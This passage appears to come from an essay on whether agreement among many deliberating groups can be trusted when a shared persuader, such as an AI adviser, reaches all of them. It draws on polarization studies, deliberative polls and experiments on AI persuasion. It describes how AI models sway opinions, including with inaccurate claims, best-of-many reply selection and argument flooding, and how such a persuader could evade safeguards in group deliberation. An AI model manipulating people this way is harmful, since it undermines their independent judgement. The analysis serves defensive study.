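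The example assumes that people count arguments instead of examining them. A group that recognised the eight new arguments as one argument in different words would again count seven arguments against four. But people often fail to notice that several reports have the same origin, as in the experiments on correlation neglect.

Mock juries show the same pattern in real discussions. In *Deliberating About Dollars*, Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000) studied more than 500 of them, with over 3,000 members in total. The juries' awards were systematically higher than the amount their median member had favoured beforehand. The researchers explained this by suggesting that arguments for higher awards are more persuasive than arguments for lower ones. If they are right, hundreds of separate juries moved the same way because one side was easier to argue, whether or not it was correct.

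According to *Deliberating about Dollars*, discussion also made the juries' awards vary more erratically. The awards moved in one direction but stayed widely scattered, as in the earlier example of a common shift. When jurors instead rated the severity of punishment on a scale, discussion raised high ratings and lowered low ones, as expected from group polarization.

### Boulder and Colorado Springs

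*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) reports the best-known experiment on polarization over political values. The researchers recruited 63 people from two Colorado cities, Boulder, which is mainly liberal, and Colorado Springs, which is mainly conservative. They screened out people whose politics did not fit their city's reputation and formed ten groups, each from a single city. The groups discussed whether the United States should sign a treaty on global warming, whether employers should practise affirmative action, and whether same-sex couples should be able to form civil unions. Members recorded their opinions privately before and after trying to reach a group decision.

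Liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and conservatives more conservative. On the climate treaty, for instance, people from Colorado Springs went from roughly neutral to strongly opposed. The views within each group also became more alike. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism*, the researchers' 2010 account, emphasises that both changes appeared even in anonymous opinions, so people were not merely saying what others in their group wanted to hear.

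An outsider who visited only the Boulder groups would have seen several separate discussions end in firmer agreement, and might have taken this as repeated confirmation of the groups' view. The Colorado Springs groups would have given equally good confirmation of the opposite view. But discussion may not have been the only cause of the firmer agreement, since Mercier and Landemore cite experiments in which people's attitudes became more extreme when they thought about a subject on their own.

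One of the researchers, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, had already named the general tendency group polarization. In *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999), he described it as a striking regularity that discussion moves groups towards more extreme positions. He traced this to social pressure and to a limited pool of arguments skewed in one direction. He suggested that taking the median of people's opinions before they talk might give far better results than letting them deliberate.

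Landemore and Mercier (2012), in *Talking It Out With Others vs. Deliberation Within*, reply that the conversations in Sunstein's evidence are not deliberation. In their account, people deliberate only if they weigh arguments for and against a claim. One person makes an argument, someone with an opposing view examines and answers it, and the first person examines the answer. By this definition, feminists who give one another further reasons for feminism are reasoning but not deliberating. Sunstein had anticipated the objection and answered that even like-minded people have somewhat different perspectives.

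The reply rests partly on definition, since one can always say that a group that polarized did not deliberate properly. Its stronger part is the evidence that groups that begin with real disagreement often do not polarize. The Colorado experiment deliberately removed most disagreement before anyone spoke, so it is a special case. It is still important here because a successful persuader would also leave groups whose members mostly agree.

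### Persuasion without polarization

A much larger experiment tested mixed groups with moderators. On 26 June 2010, AmericaSpeaks held a day of discussions about the federal budget in 19 cities. The organisers shuffled cards with table numbers to seat people at random, usually about ten to a table. Everyone received balanced reading material, and each table had a moderator who made sure everyone could speak. Esterling, Fung and Lee (2019), in *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization*, analysed surveys taken before and after the event, in which 2,793 participants at 339 tables rated six ways of reducing the deficit.

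Because people were seated at random, systematic differences between tables in how views changed could be attributed to the people they sat with. The researchers distinguished shifts along the general left-right scale, which affect opinions on many policies together, from shifts on a single policy that the general shift did not explain. They also allowed for random inconsistency in people's survey answers.

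People's views moved in the political direction their table companions leaned. The researchers reasoned that if polarization were at work, conservatives would respond especially strongly to being among conservatives, and liberals to being among liberals, but this did not happen. Opinions on individual policies also tended to move together within a table, equally for liberals, moderates and conservatives. Participants who found the discussion informative tended to move away from their own side's positions, with liberals becoming more favorable to spending cuts and conservatives to taxing the rich. An earlier AmericaSpeaks event on health care in California gave the same results.

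These findings show that ordinary people can change their minds across party lines, but they are weaker evidence against polarization than the article's title suggests. Esterling and colleagues tested whether sitting with like-minded people had an additional effect on participants' views, and a right-leaning table could end the day somewhat further right without that effect. They also point out that they tested the effect of a table's composition, not of discussion itself, since everyone took part in a discussion.

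For the same reason, the experiment could not have detected a common attack. It measured differences between tables, and a slant in the reading material would have moved every table alike. The event's purpose was also a shared influence. Participants who found the discussion informative moved towards policies that would reduce the deficit, which was what the organisers had asked them to think about. They may have understood the problem better or accepted the organisers' view of what the problem was.

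### When discussion filters out error

Discussion usually corrects some kinds of wrong answers. In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students a well-known puzzle called the selection task. In a typical version, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The solver must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people choose E, often with 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could.

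Only 9 per cent of the students who worked alone found the answer, compared with 75 per cent of groups of five or six. A majority vote among people who are right 9 per cent of the time would almost always be wrong. If the groups' members were no better than the students who worked alone, only about four groups in ten would have had a member who began with the right answer, so some groups must have worked it out together.

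In 2014, Emmanuel Trouche, Emmanuel Sander and Mercier tested whether the right answer wins because the people who have it sound sure of themselves. They showed people arguments against their answers to reasoning problems, without indicating how confident the arguer was. Many people switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and hardly anyone switched the other way. The least confident people were no more likely to switch than the most confident. In group discussions, a member with the right answer nearly always convinced the others, even if someone else was more confident.

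Discussion also helps with some questions that have no proof. In an experiment by Janet Sniezek and Rebecca Henry that Mercier and Landemore describe, people estimated how many Americans die from various causes, first alone and then in groups of three. The groups were more accurate, and nearly a third did better than their best member. Groups whose members started with more varied opinions did best.

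In four experiments published in 2015, Nadav Klein and Nicholas Epley found that people who discussed whether a speaker was lying were more accurate than people who judged alone. Most of the gain came from recognising lies, and pooling individual votes did not produce it. Discussion may therefore help a group resist a persuader who relies on deception. But the improvement was modest, on a task at which individuals do little better than guessing, and it offers no protection against a persuader who believes in the conclusion or selects only true statements.

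### What groups leave unsaid

A member who knows a decisive fact must mention it to help the others. In 1985 Garold Stasser and William Titus had groups of four students choose among three candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, 83 per cent of the groups chose the best candidate. In other groups, the researchers scattered this candidate's good points among the members, an arrangement psychologists call a hidden profile. Fewer than a quarter of those groups chose the best candidate, although their members together had the same information.

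A smaller example shows why this happens. Suppose a group of four must choose between candidate X, who has eight merits, and candidate Y, who has four. All four members know Y's merits, but each member knows only two of X's, which no one else knows, so everyone arrives knowing four merits of Y and two of X. If each member has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any merit they know, a merit that all four know has a 76 per cent chance of coming up, and a merit that only one knows has a 30 per cent chance. On average, the group hears about 3.0 merits of Y and 2.4 of X, and it confirms the wrong choice.

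Later studies found the same tendency in groups of different sizes, in longer discussions and on problems with a clear right answer (Myers, 2009, *Information Sharing in Small Group Deliberation*). Facts that everyone knows also have an advantage, because they have shaped more people's opinions before the discussion begins. In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies with more than 3,000 groups. They calculated that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups whose members all had full information.

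Groups examining a persuader's argument could have the same problem. Even if each of the hundred groups included someone who knew the best objection, most of the groups might never discuss it. They would be more likely to discuss the persuader's arguments if AI advisers had already presented them to every member. The argument-pool example assumes that people share everything they know, so it understates how much a persuader gains by making an argument familiar.

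Myers describes two ways to remove the bias towards common knowledge. Organisers can give everyone all the information beforehand or tell the group which member is the expert on what. Giving everyone the same information creates a shared channel, which may do more to change minds than the discussion it was meant to improve. Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer studied an Australian citizens' jury that met in 2000 to consider a disputed road through a rainforest. The jurors changed their minds mostly while visiting the site and hearing from witnesses, before formal deliberation began. Landemore and Mercier object that the jurors were already talking informally by then and knew they would have to debate. Either way, whoever chose the witnesses had a great deal of influence.

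Naming experts keeps the members' knowledge varied, but it also lets a persuader know whom to win over. Experts may also have their own reasons to stay silent. Myers notes that in economists' models of communication, people with different aims have reason to withhold or slant what they know. The ranchers in a mixed group might not mention evidence that cattle suffer, even if no outsider had tried to persuade them.

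### Questions on which nobody can prove the others wrong

Discussion is most reliable when someone with the right answer can show the others that their answers are wrong. In 1986 the psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis wrote that this requires a shared system of concepts and enough information. Members without the answer must also be able to recognise it when they hear it, and those who have it need the ability, time and willingness to explain it.

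The card puzzle meets these conditions because everyone agrees on what would break the rule. Many questions about values do not meet them. One member may think that a digital mind's interests count if it can suffer, while another thinks they count only if it can take part in a community with duties to others. An argument that settles the matter for one may seem irrelevant to the other, and they have no agreed way to check who is right.

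Discussion can still correct parts of their reasoning. Someone may be wrong about how a computer works, or may defend a principle that would also exclude human infants, even though they are sure that infants' interests count. A capable persuader would avoid such mistakes and rely on premises that the group has no agreed way to test.

Mercier and Landemore defend deliberation on moral and political questions, assuming only that some answers are better than others, not that anyone can prove them. In their theory, human reasoning evolved for arguing with other people. People look for arguments that support what they already believe (confirmation bias), but they judge other people's arguments more fairly, because listeners benefit from accepting good ones. When people disagree, the bias becomes useful because each side searches hard for faults in the other's case, and together they examine the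 question more thoroughly than either would alone.

This is a good reason to put convinced opponents in the same group, although mixing people can also spread a susceptible minority through every group, as the earlier voting calculation showed. It is a weaker reason to trust the result, because listeners must recognise the better answer as well as hear it, and the clearest evidence that they can comes from logic and factual questions. For citizens' forums, Mercier and Landemore rely on a general consensus among observers that participants ended up better informed and reached convincing conclusions, but observers who share the participants' moral blind spots would find those conclusions convincing too.

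Landemore and Mercier also accept two limits that matter for a common attack. Deliberation can help only so much when the pool of arguments is too small and too biased, and a group with full information may still polarize if its members' confirmation biases all point the same way. A persuader could produce both conditions before the groups met. The ranchers and vegans would then arrive already agreeing about digital minds, and they would discuss the subject much as the people of Boulder discussed civil unions.

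## What deliberative polls show about separate groups given the same materials

Deliberative polls mix people at random and give them arguments from both sides, whereas the Boulder groups consisted of people who already leaned the same way. The political scientist James Fishkin devised the polls to find out what a whole public would think about an issue if it had the time and information to consider it properly, and organisers have run them since 1994. Each poll splits its sample into small groups that all receive the same materials, so the results also give some idea of how far separate groups move together when they share sources.

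### From the first survey to the last

America in One Room was a standard deliberative poll held in Dallas in September 2019. The research organisation NORC recruited a random sample of 526 registered voters, who rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). A control group of 844 people who did not attend answered essentially the same questions. The organisers chose and worded the proposals, many of them from the presidential campaign, so every group would consider the same 47.

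Participants then received a briefing booklet with the strongest arguments for and against each proposal, and short videos based on it. Experts with opposing views and an advisory committee had checked both. In Dallas, the organisers randomly assigned people to roughly forty groups of about 13. Each group had a moderator trained to hide their own opinions and to cover the arguments in the booklet, so much of the agenda for every conversation came from the booklet.

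Between these discussions, everyone gathered to question panels of experts who disagreed with one another. The groups wrote the questions, but they all heard the same answers. They could also send factual queries to a team of neutral checkers. On the last day, participants filled in the questionnaire again in private. Nobody had asked them to vote or reach agreement.

By then each group had its own members and conversations, but the groups shared almost everything else, including the proposals, the booklet, the moderators' training, the experts and the fact-checkers. Online polls can also use the same software to moderate every group.

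### Both parties moved the same way

The organisers classed 26 of the 47 proposals as extremely polarized between Democrats and Republicans. CDDRL's *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement*, from a research centre at Stanford, counts significant short-term depolarization on 20 of them. This might suggest that the two sides met in the middle, but on many proposals they moved in the same direction and one side moved further. These are the average ratings for five of them:

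| Proposal | Democrats before | Democrats after | Republicans before | Republicans after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 | 2.39 | 7.05 | 4.72 |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return | 3.30 | 2.44 | 7.90 | 5.32 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific trade agreement | 7.16 | 8.56 | 4.24 | 6.15 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.31 | 6.34 | 3.26 | 2.57 |
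| Give every newborn a government-funded bond | 6.82 | 3.51 | 2.68 | 1.35 |

Democrats and Republicans moved in the same direction on each of these proposals over the weekend, even though they started from opposing views and probably followed different news. The control group hardly changed, so something about the event caused the shift.

People with strong opinions also changed their ratings. Republicans who had rated the refugee proposal 10 before deliberating rated it 6.49 on average afterwards. Some of that drop would have happened anyway, because people at the end of a scale can only move inwards, but the changes among people with extreme views remained significant when the organisers compared them with the control group.

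Participants moved left on immigration and right on the minimum wage and the bonds, which makes it less likely that the organisers were simply passing on their own politics. But a booklet could still be biased to the left on some proposals and to the right on others.

Participants also seem to have eventually returned to their old views, although they remained more likely to take part in civil society, according to PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022). That might not matter to a persuader if someone had already counted the groups' conclusions and acted on them.

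### Why so many groups would move together

Robert Luskin, Gaurav Sood, Fishkin and Kyu Hahn pooled 21 deliberative polls from Britain, the United States, China, Australia, Bulgaria and the European Union. The polls included 5,736 people in 372 small groups and covered 139 policy issues, giving 2,601 pairs of a group and an issue. The researchers put all opinions on a scale from 0 to 1 and looked for three ways discussion might distort them.

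- Homogenization means that members' views become more alike. It happened in 59.5 per cent of cases, but the average fall in the standard deviation was only 0.013.
- Polarization, measured as a move of the group's average towards the nearer end of the scale, happened in 45.4 per cent of cases, so groups moderated slightly more often than they polarized.
- Domination means that the group's average moves towards the initial views of its men, its better-educated members or its richer members. It happened in 45 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the kind of advantage.

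The researchers concluded that participants were mostly weighing the arguments on their merits, because social pressure would have produced far more of all three. This is good evidence that group polarization is avoidable. The results were similar outside English-speaking countries and in online polls.

However, a common attack could move every group in the same direction and still leave these measures at zero on average. Suppose ten groups start with an average of 0.4 and ten with an average of 0.6, and a slanted booklet raises everyone's answer by 0.1. The first ten have moderated and the second ten have polarized, so average polarization is zero. The spread of views within each group is unchanged, so homogenization is also zero. If the advantaged members began above their group's average in five groups of each set and below it in the other five, average domination is zero too.

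Opinions moved a good deal in the 21 polls. The average person's opinion changed by 0.203 in one direction or the other, and the average opinion of a whole sample changed by 0.092. These figures allow a rough estimate for groups. If individual changes on an issue follow a bell curve with these averages, about 65 per cent of people would move in the same direction as the sample's average. If members of the same group also influence one another no more than strangers do, the averages of about 93 per cent of groups of 15 would move in that direction, because many of the individual differences would cancel out.

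Real groups probably vary more than estimated, because members influence one another. At the AmericaSpeaks event on the federal budget, people moved in the direction their table companions leaned. But the estimate shows how a shared influence can move nearly all the groups even when it moves only a modest majority of people.

### Reading, listening and talking

The shared influence might be the booklet, the experts or the experience of talking to strangers. *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, by Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, reports a poll that separated some of these influences, held in and around New Haven, Connecticut, in March 2002. The 133 participants, in 16 groups, considered whether local towns should share some of their property-tax revenue and what should happen to the regional airport. The researchers randomly assigned eight groups to discuss taxes first and eight to discuss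 the airport first. All participants had received briefing materials on both issues, and they answered the questionnaire again after the first session.

One measure, on a scale from −1 to 1, compared support for non-compulsory tax sharing with support for each town keeping control of its own revenue. By the middle of the weekend, the groups that had discussed taxes had moved 0.313 towards sharing. The groups that had discussed the airport had moved by −0.012, so having the booklet at home had made almost no difference to them. When they discussed taxes in their turn, they moved 0.318 towards sharing. (That second change also reflects a Sunday session on both issues.)

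Two sets of eight groups, meeting one after the other, shifted their views by almost exactly the same amount. The researchers could not tell whether the groups' own conversations had caused the shift, because each session also included questions to a panel of experts and advocates. The groups may have found the same reasons independently if conversation changed people's minds, but if the panels changed them, the groups had heard those reasons from the same few people or from people chosen by the same organisers.

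Opinions on the airport moved less than opinions on tax sharing, and most of the change had happened by the middle of the weekend, even in groups that had not yet discussed the airport. Farrar and colleagues think this is because people already knew more about it. In the previous year, the main local newspaper had run 74 articles on the airport's expansion but mentioned tax sharing only seven times. If they are right, organised discussion moves people most on questions they have barely considered, which for most people would include the moral standing of digital minds.

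A much larger poll, Europolis, took place near Brussels in May 2009. Sanders (2012) reports in *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment* that 348 people from across the European Union spent three days discussing immigration and climate change, while 729 others served as a control group. In interviews, participants' support for fighting climate change at the expense of economic growth, on a scale from 0 to 10, rose from 5.87 in April to 6.29 on arrival and 6.65 on departure, then fell to 6.32 by August.

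More than half of the rise between April and departure had therefore happened before any group met. Participants had received briefing materials by then, but they may also have followed the news more closely because they knew they would have to discuss it. Nobody interviewed the control group at that point, so it is unclear how much opinion was changing anyway. By August the control group had moved 0.24 in the same direction, compared with 0.45 for the participants.

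Sanders tested five explanations for the effect of the event as a whole. Participants might have been unusually willing to change their minds, learned more about the issues, had better discussions, conformed to their small groups, or responded to the experts, politicians and briefing materials. None of these explained the changes consistently, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to rely on agreement between groups.

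### The same question in different places

An error in one booklet cannot mislead participants who read a different one, so polls in different places provide a better test than many groups in one hotel reading the same booklet. Polls in Brussels and Dallas, held ten years apart, are suggestive. They used different booklets, experts and languages, and in both places participants became more favourable to immigrants.

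But the two events used the same basic design, and Fishkin was involved in both. *Deliberative Procedures as Social Technology* lists more liberal and tolerant attitudes among the documented effects of deliberative polls. If spending a friendly weekend with strangers makes people more generous towards outsiders, polls everywhere could agree about immigration whatever the arguments in the booklets. People would disagree about whether that generosity is an improvement in judgement or a side effect of the setting.

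Europolis participants came to think better of the European Union, although the two topics they discussed were immigration and climate change. An earlier Europe-wide poll, Tomorrow's Europe, had not had this effect. Sanders suggests the reason may be that immigration and climate change lend themselves to Europe-wide solutions. If so, an organiser could have changed what people thought of the European Union just by choosing the topics.

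### Who chooses the materials

Either good or slanted information could shift separate groups' views in the same direction. Adding more groups with the same booklet wouldn't show which kind caused the shift, and the same is true of groups that share an AI adviser.

On his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson objects that deliberative forums leave too much to their organisers, who choose the information, the experts, the participants and the rules for who speaks when. In his view, successful trials show only that particular experts made good choices in particular settings, as judged by reviewers who were mostly those same experts. He argues that the trials do not show that such experts would remain trustworthy with much more power. He prefers prediction markets, in which people bet on the outcomes of policies, because they leave less to anyone's discretion and researchers have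 tested them against people with strong incentives to corrupt them.

To guard against bias, the organisers of deliberative polls let people with opposing views vet the booklet, put competing experts on the panels and collect opinions in private. The advisory committee for America in One Room included the Republican lawyer Ben Ginsberg and the Democratic strategist Bob Shrum, each of whom would probably object to a booklet that favoured the other's party.

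These precautions work best against a slant that one of the known sides would notice. They do little about an assumption that all the advisers share, or an objection that none of them has thought of. Balance can also misrepresent the case, as when a booklet gives five arguments on each side although there are seven good ones for the proposal and three against. A persuader who got a weak position recognised as one of the two sides would therefore secure half the booklet for it.

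Hanson seems right that discretion is the weak point, but his alternative wouldn't help with the hundred groups' question, because no event would settle a bet on it.

### Measuring whether people reasoned well

Organisers could also look at how people reasoned, without judging what they concluded. Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023), in *How Deliberation Happens*, developed a deliberative reason index and applied it to 19 forums. Participants say how far they agree with 20 to 40 statements about an issue, and then rank a few policies. For each pair of people, the researchers calculate one correlation between their responses to the statements, $r_c$, and another between their policy rankings, $r_p$. The pair's inconsistency is

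$$d = \frac{|r_c - r_p|}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Two people who agree strongly about the considerations ($r_c = 0.8$) but hardly at all about policy ($r_p = 0.1$) have an inconsistency of about 0.49. Two people who agree only slightly on both ($r_c = r_p = 0.3$) have an inconsistency of 0. The index combines these inconsistencies so that more consistent groups score higher. A group can therefore score high without reaching a consensus, as long as its members disagree about policy to the same degree that they disagree about the considerations.

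The index rose in 16 of the 19 forums. Taking part raised it by 0.113 on average, on a scale that in practice runs mostly from 0 to 1, but the data cover only 387 of the 722 participants. The index rose from −0.07 to 0.49 in the Australian citizens' jury on the rainforest road. Before that jury met, campaigners' slogans had divided people who largely agreed about what mattered. In a Swedish study, the index rose substantially in two groups that deliberated but not in a control group.

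Activities that built trust and shared norms at the start, such as letting participants write their own rules for discussion, helped most. Without them, groups handled complex issues less well, and having a direct influence on policy could make their reasoning on those issues worse. The hundred groups could have the same problems, because their question is very complex and people might act on their answer.

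Niemeyer and colleagues consider whether groups could have scored higher just by absorbing the experts' way of seeing the issue. They think this is unlikely when the experts disagree, and see nothing wrong with people adopting an expert's framework after reflection. By design, the index does not measure whether the considerations are true. Suppose a persuader uses a false argument to convince a group that digital minds cannot suffer, and its members therefore oppose protecting them. They could score very well because their reasons match their conclusion. If the persuader had instead pressured them into opposing protection while they still disagreed about whether digital minds can suffer, their policy rankings would agree more than their reasons did, and the score would tend to fall. The index could therefore help organisers detect pressure, but not the attack that worried Dai most, a mistaken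 argument that people sincerely accept.

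## Whether the same persuasion moves different people alike

A mistaken argument can win over most of the hundred groups only if it persuades many kinds of people. The political scientist Alexander Coppock argued in *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) that political information usually does. When people with opposing views receive the same information, both sides tend to move in its direction by similar amounts. They still disagree afterwards because they started far apart, so an observer can easily conclude that neither side moved. Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck reported a similar pattern in 2020 from 59 experiments on political advertising, where the effects were small regardless of who sent the advert or who saw it.

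Coppock's claim is encouraging for anyone who hopes that evidence can persuade people whatever their politics. But if Coppock is right, recruiting both ranchers and vegans protects against an attack much less than organisers might expect, because the same message would shift both groups in the same direction and by similar amounts, despite their different opinions.

### What similar averages can hide

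Nobody can observe how far an argument moved one particular person, because nobody can see what that person would have thought without it. Write $Y_i(1)$ for person $i$'s opinion after hearing the argument and $Y_i(0)$ for the opinion the same person would otherwise have had. The effect on that person is

$$\tau_i = Y_i(1) - Y_i(0),$$

and researchers only ever see one of the two terms. They therefore choose at random who hears the argument and compare the average opinions of those who heard it and those who did not. To find out whether ranchers and vegans respond differently, they make this comparison separately for each and subtract one result from the other.

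Testing whether persuasion affects two groups differently takes far more people than measuring its overall effect. If half the sample are ranchers and half are vegans, the margin of error for the difference between their effects is twice the margin for the overall effect, so estimating the difference with the same precision takes four times as many people. A study can find no difference between two kinds of people only because it was too small to detect one.

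Even if the average effects are equal, some individuals may resist completely. Suppose an argument moves a proposal's opponents by an average of 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. It might move all of them by 10 points, or move a fifth of them by 50 and the rest not at all. If the opponents' opinions are spread evenly between 0 and 50, and anyone above 50 counts as a supporter, a fifth of them become supporters in both cases.

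The difference appears when the persuader tries again. If every opponent moves 10 points each time, all of them have changed sides after five rounds. If only a fifth of the opponents are susceptible, the rest are still opposed by then, and they can tell everyone else what they think is wrong with the argument.

The spread of opinions gives some indication of which case applies. If $\sigma_0$ and $\sigma_1$ are the standard deviations of opinion without and with the argument, and $\sigma_\tau$ is the standard deviation of the individual effects, then

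$$\sigma_1^2 = \sigma_0^2 + \sigma_\tau^2 + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y(0), \tau).$$

In the example, the standard deviation stays at about 14 points if everyone moves by 10, and rises to about 25 if a random fifth move by 50. But an unchanged spread doesn't prove that everyone responded alike. Even when individuals respond very differently, the spread may not grow if the people furthest from the persuader's position move most, because the covariance between starting opinion and movement is then negative.

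### What makes an AI system persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion. In them, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 AI models, which argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. Talking with a model moved people 41 to 52 per cent further than reading a 200-word message by the same model.

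The researchers gave the models eight persuasion strategies, including telling stories and appealing to the listener's moral values. Providing facts and evidence worked best, 27 per cent better than a plain instruction to be persuasive. In general, people changed their views more when a model made a larger number of checkable claims.

Another AI model, whose ratings the researchers compared with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81 per cent of the claims as accurate. But the methods that made models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. One version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62 per cent of its claims when told to use information and 78 per cent when told to use another strategy. The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion, since telling a model to fabricate information produced more errors without persuading people more.

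One of the methods closely resembles the attack Dai and Christiano discussed, in which the persuader drafts several natural remarks and sends the most effective one. At each turn, one model wrote at least twelve possible replies, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, picked the one it predicted would persuade best. This added 2.3 points to an effect of 7.3 for models with public weights, but only about 0.6 points for commercial models, perhaps because their replies varied less.

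The researchers estimated that a persuader who combined the best methods could move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.1 points. Opponents have more room to move, so the larger shift does not show that they are more gullible. But it does mean that expecting the hundred groups to move in parallel may be too optimistic, because the groups that started furthest from the persuader's position would move the most towards it.

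Voters in real elections also moved in whichever direction the AI system argued. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiments in the United States, Canada and Poland that Vanguard described. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, pro-Trump chatbots moved Harris voters towards Trump, and pro-Harris chatbots moved Trump voters towards Harris. The conversations lasted about six minutes, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*.

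The effects were larger in Canada and Poland than in the United States, but people in all three countries moved towards the model's candidate. Nature Asia notes that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, so a warning would not have been enough to protect them. In a commentary, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai describe another shared risk. A model may have more information about one side of an issue than the other, and can then spread inaccuracies unevenly even if it is instructed to be truthful.

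### AI systems against expert humans

Human experts would have to be at least as persuasive as AI systems to balance their influence on groups. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

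The debaters moved people by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved them by 4.6 points more. Eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI, did not significantly improve the debaters' results. The AI's advantage disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants were poor at telling which claims were false, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

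The researchers also divided participants into 49 subgroups by 14 characteristics, including politics, demographics and psychology. The AI was significantly more persuasive than the humans in 45 of them, by 3.3 to 9.0 points. Its advantage was larger among people who initially favoured the position less and among people who knew less about the issue. The other 12 characteristics made no significant difference to its advantage.

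These tests measure the gap between AI and human persuaders, not how susceptible people are to AI. A subgroup that moved five points less for every kind of persuader would show the same gap as everyone else. The results are still discouraging for anyone hoping to find a type of person whom AI systems cannot persuade.

Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking with an AI model, while about half resisted. Human persuaders converted 24 to 34 per cent, depending on the kind of persuader. But as in the earlier model of a shared adviser, a 60 per cent majority is lost once one in six of its members switches. Even the least effective human persuaders converted a larger share than that, although some of those people might have switched without any persuasion.

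### Writing a different argument for each person

If deliberators differ in what persuades them, a persuader could try to overcome this by tailoring the argument to each one. So far, most experiments have found little benefit from tailoring. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had GPT-4 use data about each reader to write tailored political messages. These were not significantly more persuasive than generic messages. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

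Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had enough participants to measure a small gain from tailoring arguments to each person. They gave models each person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and trained some models on nine further details, such as age and party. Tailoring added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) found a larger benefit when GPT-4 had personal information about the people it debated.

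If tailoring adds only 5 per cent, a persuader can send everybody the same argument and lose almost nothing. The small gain may also mean that people respond alike, because tailoring can help only if different arguments suit different people. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues interpret their result this way. If Salvi and colleagues' result is the better guide, people differ and a single message would leave some unmoved, but a persuader could use an AI system to write other messages for them.

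The hundred groups would be safer if people differed and nobody could predict how. The small gain is compatible with this. Suppose there are two arguments, and each person would move by $8.5 + d$ points in response to one and $8.5 - d$ in response to the other, with half the population preferring each. If a model picks a person's more persuasive argument with probability $g$, the average effect is

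$$8.5 + (2g - 1)d.$$

A gain of 0.43 could mean that the model always picks correctly and $d$ is only 0.43, so people hardly differ. It could also mean that the model picks correctly 55 per cent of the time and $d$ is 4.3, so one argument moves a person three times as far as the other. In the second case, the differences between people protect them only while persuaders are bad at guessing which argument will work on whom, and an AI adviser that talks with someone for a year has many chances to learn what moves them.

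Even the untailored models in these experiments adapted to their listeners to some extent, since they read and answered what people wrote. They could also make many claims, which reduced the need to guess which one would persuade a particular person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest that making more claims might be more persuasive because each person is then more likely to meet the argument they are most receptive to. They could not distinguish this from other explanations, such as people treating a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

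If their suggestion is right, a persuader could overcome a group's diversity by making many claims, without knowing anything about its members. Suppose each person would be won over by only one claim in twenty, and different people by different claims. A human-speed conversation with 12 claims would win over 46 per cent of people, and one with 37 claims would win over 85 per cent.

### Deliberative polls as a standard for AI influence

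Most AI systems that people consult are not instructed to persuade them, but they still change people's opinions. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compares these changes with those in deliberative polls. It proposes the polls as a standard for legitimate influence, because people who disagree about where opinions should end up might still accept balanced information and discussion with opponents as a fair way to change opinions.

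The researchers took 65 proposals on 12 topics from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. The proposals covered taxes, benefits, energy, voting and how chatbots should behave. They recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned each to one topic and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters discussed the topic with the model, and the rest talked with it about travel. In the policy discussions, the models' only instruction was not to reveal their name or maker.

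After about ten minutes, 44 per cent of those who had discussed a topic said that the conversation had changed their views. The average person's ratings had moved up or down by about one point on a scale from 0 to 10. Proposals that had gained support in the deliberative polls also tended to gain it in these conversations, and the correlation was statistically significant for both the political proposals and those about chatbots. People who talked about travel showed no such correlation.

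The six models influenced people in much the same way. Their effects differed significantly on only one topic, targets for greenhouse gas emissions, and that difference was no longer significant after correcting for the twelve topics tested. Only about 43 people discussed each topic with each model, so the experiment could have missed moderate differences. Participants noticed differences in style, and rated DeepSeek's model as more compelling and enjoyable than GPT-5, but these impressions were only weakly related to how their opinions changed.

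Opinions became more varied in the conversations, where their standard deviation rose by 0.11 points on the political proposals and 0.10 on those about chatbots. In the polls, it had fallen by 0.13. The increase in the conversations was significant, but not significantly larger than in the travel group ($p = 0.07$). The average gap between Democrats and Republicans had narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls, but it did not shrink in the conversations.

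### Better information or one shared push

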